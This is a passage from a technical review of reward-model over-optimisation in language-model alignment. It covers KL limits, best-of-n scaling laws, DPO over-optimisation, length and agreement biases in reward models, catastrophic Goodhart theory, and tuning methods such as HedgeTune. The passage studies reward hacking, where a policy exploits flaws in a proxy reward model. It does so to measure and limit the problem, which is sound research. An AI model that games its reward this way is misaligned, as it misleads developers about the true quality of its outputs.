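A per-token limit allows more total divergence as the maximum length grows. He and colleagues used $k=1.5$ as a typical setting, which allows 300 nats over 200 tokens. If a developer raised the maximum length to 1,000 tokens and kept $k$ the same, the limit would grow to 1,500 nats. Keeping the total at 300 nats would mean lowering $k$ to 0.3, which would pull every response closer to the reference, including short ones that don't use the extra length. A per-token limit suits a developer who wants each passage to resemble the reference equally closely, while a fixed total is better for limiting how much the response differs as a whole.

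Averaging over prompts can hide much more. An average divergence of 5 nats across 100 prompts could mean 5 nats on each, or 2 nats on 95 of them and 62 nats on the other five. Length control calibrated on average divergence could produce either result. The prompts with high divergence may also be the ones that matter most. He and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B excerpts from novels, requests for biographies and recent story prompts from Reddit. The most extreme per-token divergences from the safe model were most common for the novel excerpts, some of which Llama had probably memorised. A test set with only a few such excerpts would still have a low average divergence.

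Even a limit on every prompt is an average over the responses that the decoder might give. Suppose the reference would produce a particular 50-token passage with probability $q=e^{-100}$, or about 13.5% per token. If the divergence is at most $K$, the decoder's probability $P$ of producing the passage satisfies

$$P\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

With $K=5$, the model could still produce the passage up to 5.7% of the time. With $K=300$, the formula guarantees no protection, so the evidence for reduced copying at that setting is purely experimental.

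He and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits the largest log-ratio instead of the average. At each position, no token can have more than $e^{k_t}$ times its probability under the safe model. With a total limit of 5 nats, the passage's probability could be at most $e^{5}\times e^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{41}$. In their tests, the stricter version gave a better tradeoff for fluency but a worse one for factuality. They prefer the average version for copyright because courts consider the overall similarity of two works, so a single improbable token matters little.

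## What happens to real quality when divergence is allowed to grow?

A decoder can stay within its KL budget and still over-optimise, so that true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers saw this many times before anyone measured it carefully, because plotting true reward against KL divergence takes a great many human judgements.

### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the gold reward. They then used 90,000 of the model's comparisons between pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Using either PPO or best-of-n, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against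 each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. They scaled the gold reward so that the SFT model averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

As divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to better gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

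Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes that the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently not a perfect judge either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, which is a further source of over-optimisation.

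### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold curves had simple shapes when they plotted them against the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they erode; this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight of earlier sections. Each optimisation method has its own coefficients, which change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

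Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n:

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning:

$$\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\; d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)},\qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

The best-of-n gain disappears at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning gain disappears when the KL divergence is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

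As an illustration, take best-of-n with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The last column uses the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 150 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1,400 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 24 million |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 200 billion |

The curve is flat around its peak, so stopping at 4 nats keeps 96% of the maximum gain. With these coefficients, losing the whole gain would take more samples than anyone would draw. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, its gain would peak at 7.4 nats and fall to zero at 55 nats, and training can reach that distance.

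In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Some changes to a policy, such as swapping one phrase for an equivalent one, also add divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. The KL value at which quality peaks for one method is therefore not a safe limit for another. On a plot of gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

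Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

### A KL penalty did not improve the curve

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score at that divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in each update, which slows its drift from the reference even without an explicit penalty.

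The gold score in these runs still depended on how far the policy had diverged, and stopping at the right distance avoided the decline. The penalty was one way to stop there, but it didn't improve the text at that distance.

The result weakens any comparison of decoding methods that uses only a proxy reward-KL curve. The penalty raised the proxy curve without improving gold reward, so a decoding rule with a higher proxy curve might not produce better text either. Xuan Qi and colleagues rely on this kind of curve to argue for length control and KL threshold control.

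Other decoding methods may not follow the same gold curve. PPO and best-of-n followed different ones, and Gao and colleagues didn't test mixing or switching. If training has pushed an aligned policy past its peak, mixing it with the reference might give the same gold reward at each divergence as training did, or it might produce better text at the same divergence. Finding out would require scoring outputs at several mixing coefficients with a gold reward or human raters.

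### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the related method SLiC. They tried seven penalty weights for each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

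As divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty, which allows more divergence, usually did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged furthest, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

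Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, but they don't show which formula describes it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that constrain the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is minimised whenever A and B have equal probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% is optimal, but so is one that gives each 1% and puts 98% on C, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

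The team also tested whether length caused the over-optimisation by adding a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the tradeoff between win rate and divergence, but quality still peaked and fell, and the penalty may even have made the decline worse. At low divergence, the model did worse than one with standard training. Length explained more of the log-ratio between policy and reference in weaker models and at smaller KL budgets, so the team suggested that models with limited capacity learn simple features first. Other features can then cause over-optimisation at larger divergences.

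A DPO-trained policy may therefore have moved past the point of best quality before decoding begins. If so, moving partway back towards the reference could improve quality as well as reduce divergence. Moving further from the reference can also help, as Liu and colleagues found when mixing coefficients above 1 beat their original aligned model.

### Why longer answers score higher

Reward models score longer answers higher partly because people prefer them. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, and a reward model trained on people's choices can learn to reward length itself.

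Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured this effect in reward models they trained on public dialogue data. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred response 80.7% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 56.9% of the time when it was the shorter one. For a model based on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than guessing. For the Qwen-based model, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly.

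Zhao and colleagues then trained a version of the reward model whose scores depended less on length. With the Qwen models, best-of-8 selection using this version chose answers averaging 125 tokens instead of 148, and the length-corrected win rate over the SFT model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. When the reward models labelled data for DPO, switching to the new version cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. The length bias thus lowered the win rate in both settings, and it produced much longer answers after training than after selection.

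Some newer reward models are biased towards short answers instead of long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models near the top of a standard leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa. They gave each model an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, a correct one of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The older model could not distinguish the correct solution from the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but it strongly favoured the wordy version over the incorrect one. Several of the newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Optimising against these models could make answers too short.

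Other biases were harder to remove. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, it scored agreement with the user higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activations, but the same technique couldn't reduce the bias towards agreement without harming useful behaviour.

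Correcting for length alone also improved accuracy only slightly. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics problems, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

The biases above are systematic. A reward model can also make rare but enormous errors, and then even a very small KL divergence may not protect quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential:

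$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{\lambda t}\,\Pr(X>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }\lambda>0$$

They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. To construct one, pick a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above it from $q$ to $p$, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged. The divergence is then

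$$\mathrm{KL}=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With $p=1/t$, the policy rarely produces responses that score above $t$, but they raise the average reward by roughly one point or more, whatever the value of $t$. The KL divergence this requires depends on the tail of the reward distribution. The table compares a power-law tail, where $q=t^{-3}$, with an exponential tail, where $q=e^{-t}$.

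| Score threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding it, $p$ | KL with the power law | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the power law, the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. With the exponential tail, which counts as light under this definition, it approaches 1 nat, and with a normal distribution it would keep growing.

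The resulting policy almost always behaves like the reference, so its true reward is about the same. Its high average score comes from a few responses that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They proved that optimisation can leave true reward no higher than before, which is a milder result than the name suggests.

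Heavy tails also undermine the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If $r$ is heavy-tailed, the normalising constant $Z$, which is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference, is infinite for every $\beta$. A real model has a finite set of possible responses and therefore a finite $Z$, but a few extreme scores could dominate it.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training or decoding would find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that an ordinary KL penalty would more often let both reward and divergence grow. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, because a policy at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. They support this with an informal argument.

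Bounding the reward prevents the problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, Mroueh's limit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ allows a policy at 0.002 nats to gain at most about 0.03. But the bound can introduce error if the true reward is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would become insensitive to very large gains and losses.

### Why light tails are safer but not always safe

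Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They then checked the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal on random text. Starling 7B's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous on random text. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising average reward by less than 0.03.

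These results suggest light tails, but they seem to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen without any heavy tails. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with means $\mu_c>\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c<\sigma_w$. Correct answers score higher on average, so best-of-n helps at first. With enough samples, though, the highest score nearly always belongs to a wrong answer, because wrong answers' scores vary more. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

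$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, $n^*$ is about 260, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers $n^*$ to 7. The formula gives the scale at which over-optimisation becomes a risk, not the exact best $n$.

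Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the limits for best-of-n when true reward is bounded:

| Error in the proxy reward | True reward as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all responses | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the reference's average |
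| Normal, with the widest spread for poor responses | Can fall below the reference's average |

Best-of-n avoids the most extreme form of catastrophic Goodhart, in which proxy reward grows without limit at almost no divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the proxy reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a class that includes many heavy-tailed rewards but not power laws. True reward can still fall back as in the table, because the bound applies only to proxy reward.

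### How often quality falls in practice

Recent tests give conflicting results on how common the decline is. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three small language models and four reward models. Accuracy typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept increasing; Khalaf and colleagues call this turning point the hacking threshold. Hsu and colleagues also found that the shape of the upper tail varied widely from prompt to prompt. They use "heavy-tailed" for a bounded reward with many scores close to its maximum, so we can't tell from their measurements whether Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies.

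Gui and colleagues found fewer failures when they examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and had dropped 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, choosing by reward was worse than choosing at random from the start, and lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

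One of those three was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. So a light tail in the overall scores doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are good.

The smaller number of failures may partly reflect the smaller search, since best-of-32 reaches at most 2.5 nats and best-of-1,024 reaches 5.9. Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw affecting only the top fraction $\delta$ of responses has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$, so a test with 32 samples can't show that 1,000 would be safe. Direct measurements of the tail have the same problem. If one response in a million had an absurdly high score, a sample of 16,000 would miss it 98% of the time. Best-of-n would also miss it at any practical $n$, but a method that trains against the reward model or follows its gradient might find it.

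## How should the limit be chosen?

Every decoder described so far has at least one setting that a person has to choose. Better sampling does not remove this choice. Madhow and colleagues, for instance, approximate the KL-optimal policy with little compute but take the penalty weight $\beta$ as given. The ideal setting maximises true reward, so finding it requires some information about true reward.

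### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues study methods with a setting $\theta$, such as the $n$ in best-of-n, where raising $\theta$ increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average true reward. Reward hacking, their term for over-optimisation, occurs if there is a setting $\theta^\dagger$ with

$$f(\theta^\dagger)>f(\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta>\theta^\dagger$$

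They define the hacking threshold as the largest such setting. Taken literally, this definition doesn't work, because every setting past a single peak qualifies. In practice, they use the term for the peak itself.

Their analysis replaces each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the reference's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $r_t(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$, and $p_\theta(u)$ is the density of the percentiles that the method selects, then

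$$f(\theta)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,p_\theta(u)\,du$$

In best-of-n, the selected response's proxy-score percentile $u$, written as a fraction, has density $p_n(u)=nu^{n-1}$. In one example, true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it rises with the proxy score up to the 92nd percentile and then falls sharply. On a scale where the best responses have true reward 1, a single response averages 0.19, best-of-12 averages 0.68 and best-of-80 averages only 0.32. Average true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats.

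The main theorem is that $f$ changes direction at most once. It holds when the true reward is bounded and the method meets two conditions, both of which best-of-n satisfies. First, for any two settings $\theta_1<\theta_2$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(u)/p_{\theta_1}(u)$ must rise with $u$, so a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. Second, the derivative $\partial_\theta\log p_\theta(u)$ must be continuous and rise with $u$.

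Khalaf and colleagues then distinguish four patterns according to how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy scale:

| Pattern | True reward at the lowest proxy scores | True reward at the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rising | Rising |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling |
| "Reward grokking", a fall and then a recovery | Falling | Rising |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling |

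The right-hand column correctly predicts behaviour at large $n$. The other column is less reliable because best-of-n starts from $n=1$, where responses come from every percentile. Moving from one response to best-of-2 changes the average true reward by twice the covariance between $r_t(u)$ and $u$, which depends on the true reward at all percentiles. If true reward rose over the lowest tenth of proxy scores and fell over the rest, the table would predict hacking, but best-of-2 would already be worse than a single response.

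The theorem is also too broad as stated. Its proof applies a result about a fixed function of $u$ to a function that changes with $\theta$. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 82nd and 90th percentiles and between percentiles 99.8 and 99.9, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n picks a response between percentiles $a$ and $b$ with probability $b^n-a^n$, which gives two peaks:

| $n$ | 1 | 7 | 70 | 693 | 5,000 |
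|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if $r_t(u)$ itself changes direction at most once. That is plausible for many reward models, but a developer has to check it, because otherwise a search that stops at the first decline could miss a later peak.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and returns response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy reward and $\lambda=1/\beta$. With four responses scoring 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, setting $\lambda=5$ returns the top one 72% of the time. At $\lambda=0$ the method samples from the reference, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches best-of-n. A developer can therefore draw many candidates without always returning the one with the highest score, which is the score most likely to be an overestimate, but has to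 tune $\lambda$ as well as $n$.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, has only one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result. The selected percentile has density

$$q_\mu(u)=(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL-optimal policy has a density proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. Best-of-Poisson is close to this policy because its density has the same exponential shape, multiplied by a factor that changes slowly. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that, at equal average proxy reward, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats above the optimum.

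However, ordinary best-of-n is nearly as good under the same assumption, with an excess KL divergence of at most about 0.024 nats at whole values of $n$. Best-of-Poisson is useful in practice mostly because $\mu$ can take any positive value, whereas $n$ must be a whole number and so jumps from 1 to 2. Both comparisons are with the best policy for percentiles, which can differ from the best policy for raw scores.

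### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the slope of $f$ is zero:

1. Collect responses from the reference policy, with a proxy score and a true-reward score for each.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Use these pairs to estimate the slope of average true reward at any given setting.
4. Find where the slope is zero, by bisection or Newton's method. For best-of-n, round the answer to a whole number.

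For best-of-n, step 4 solves

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

In the example where true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, expected true reward is highest at $n=\sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the average covariance between true reward and proxy percentile among the weighted candidates is zero. At that point, favouring higher scores slightly more no longer increases expected true reward.

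The algorithm can reuse one labelled sample from the reference for every value of $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$, without running the language model again. But a zero slope can also occur at the bottom of a curve that falls and then recovers, so it is worth plotting $f$ as well. The theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, for which Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability with simple density estimates.

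They tested the approach in two settings. In the first, a small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model supplied the true reward. The proxy reward was the same, except that they reversed the order of the best responses. They measured each method's chance of choosing a response with a true reward at least 10% higher than a random response's. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, best-of-n eventually got worse as $n$ grew. From about $n=50$, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ did 10% better than best-of-n.

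The second test had more realistic errors. The team trained 44-million-parameter proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger reward model, and made 25% of the labels wrong in half of the runs. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. Tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as $n$ grew. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and sampling from the reference was best. In others, true reward fell or stayed flat before recovering at large $n$.

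### The price is true-reward labels

HedgeTune needs scores from a more reliable judge as well as the proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model or a compute-intensive reward model as the judge, for a one-time calibration. The calibration is only as accurate as that judge, and both of their tests treated a reward model's scores as the true reward.

The labels also have to cover the high-scoring responses that best-of-n tends to choose. Half of best-of-100's choices come from the top 0.7% of proxy scores, and a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about seven of those. Since proxy scoring takes little compute, a developer can score many responses, label a larger share of the high scorers, and correct for the uneven sampling in the estimate.

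A single calibration also averages over prompts. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance where over-optimisation begins on a particular prompt. They change what the limit measures instead.

### Why KL can miss the danger

The idea comes from earlier work on training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. They rely on a quantity called coverage:

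$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Coverage is 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives, so a larger value means that the reference covers the policy less well. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the reference's responses, $\hat r$ its score and $r^*$ the true reward. Then a standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

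$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big|\le\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Coverage therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the new policy's text than on the reference's. In Huang's scaling, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence is $(C-1)/2$, so penalising it penalises this risk directly.

KL divergence can be small even when coverage is very large. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one overrated response from one in a million to 5%. Its KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, about the same as that of the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ in the two-answer example. But $C$ is about 2,500 for the first policy and 2.3 for the second. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a very large increase in a response's probability can add little to it.

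If rewards span a range $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$, while the limit under a χ² penalty is $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. The same $\beta$ doesn't restrict the policy equally under both penalties, because they have different units, but the KL limit grows far faster as $\beta$ shrinks.

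The best policy under a χ² penalty is

$$\pi_\chi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau}{\beta}\Big)$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It can help with the flawed proxy from earlier, where good answers have probability 0.19 and proxy reward 1, and an overrated worthless answer has probability 0.01 and proxy reward 2. With a KL penalty, no value of $\beta$ gives a good answer more than 52% of the time. With a χ² penalty, $\beta=0.21$ gives one 90% of the time. That policy is 1.63 nats from the reference, whereas the best KL-penalised one is 1.00 nats away, so a tight KL budget would have ruled out the better policy. The χ² penalty still needs tuning, since at $\beta=0.01$ it too gives only the overrated answer.

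### Best-of-n with a χ² limit

Huang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in InferenceTimePessimism, a rejection-sampling alternative to best-of-n. It draws $N$ responses from the reference and uses their scores to estimate $\tau$. It then goes through responses in random order, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight in the formula above, and returns the first it accepts. This takes on the order of $R/\beta$ draws, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas rejection sampling from the KL-optimal policy can require $e^{R/\beta}$.

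In best-of-n, the one setting $n$ controls both the amount of computation and the degree of caution. Huang and colleagues proved that its shortfall in true reward, compared with a good policy of coverage $C$, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but it enlarges the second by exposing more of the reward model's mistakes. With the best $n$, the bound is roughly $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. InferenceTimePessimism reaches $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$, which is provably the best guarantee any method can give, up to a constant factor. If $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two expressions are 0.10 and 0.03. The second guarantee depends on the choice of $\beta$. Its ideal value is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, but a developer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$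 nor $C$.

In experiments, the benefit depended on the reward model. These are the changes in Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, relative to one response, with up to 8,192 samples per question:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM, 8B | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Being cautious prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but gave up a sizeable gain with the strongest. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-n always used all the samples. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when they also tuned $n$, as their theory predicts for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They expect the new method to have a larger advantage when answer quality has more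 than two levels, but their small test on AlpacaEval 2 was too noisy to show one.

### How much smoothing?

Soft best-of-n is a simpler way to be cautious. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, its divergence from the reference is at most

$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\lambda R}}$$

With $N=16$, $R=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the limit is 0.90 nats. The formula comes from the most favourable case for any response, where it scores $R$ and the other $N-1$ all score 0, so it limits every response's log-ratio as well as the average. A developer can therefore use it to set a hard limit for each prompt before generating anything. As $N$ grows, the limit approaches $\lambda R$. For large $\lambda$ it approaches $\log N$, which is looser than the usual best-of-n formula.

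Their regret analysis bounds the gap in true reward between soft best-of-n and the best possible policy. With many samples, two terms remain. One shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, because a larger $\lambda$ makes better use of the scores. The other grows with $\lambda$, because the relevant error moves from the reward model's average squared error towards its worst error on any response. The bound is better with smoothing if the worst error is much larger than the average one, and better with plain best-of-n if the reward model is exact.

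These results compare only upper bounds on the gaps. The bounds also contain a factor of $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of giving a top-scoring response. If $p$ is one in a million, the factor is 1,000, and the bound will usually exceed the whole reward range. The analysis explains why an intermediate $\lambda$ can be best but can't determine its value. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and a weak reward model, Aminian and colleagues found that quality fell at large $N$ and that smoothing reduced the fall.

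### Do these results help to set t or b?

The theorem's conditions suggest that true reward may change direction more than once as $t$ varies in length control or $b$ varies in KL threshold decoding, even though each method has only one parameter. This is an inference that Khalaf and colleagues do not discuss.

Best-of-n chooses between responses only by their proxy scores, so responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities and $r_t(u)$ is the same for every $n$. A switching rule does not use proxy scores. Changing $t$ changes which responses receive a given score, and may therefore change their average quality $r_t(u)$, which the theorem requires to be fixed.

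The definition of the hacking threshold also assumes that a stronger setting raises both proxy reward and divergence. However, the earlier examples showed that raising $t$ can lower the reward and raising $b$ can increase the divergence.

Whole-response mixing fits the theory much better than token-by-token mixing, which only approximates it. Whole-response mixing multiplies the reference distribution by $e^{a\,r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the aligned policy's implicit reward and $a$ is the setting. The theorem requires this form. If true reward changes direction at most once as implicit reward rises, it also changes direction at most once as $a$ rises.

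The practical way to choose $t$ and $b$ is a direct search. A developer could try $t=0$, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200, along with the full aligned policy, and collect true-reward labels for each setting. This requires more labelling than HedgeTune because each setting produces new text. The search should cover the whole range, since the true reward may have more than one peak.

### What to measure

This advice is practical judgement rather than a result from these papers. The true-reward labels should come from people or from a judge independent of the reward model used to train the aligned policy. With 400 paired comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish settings that differ by two or three points. Choosing the highest of several noisy results also favours settings that scored well by chance, so the chosen setting needs a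 second test on fresh prompts.

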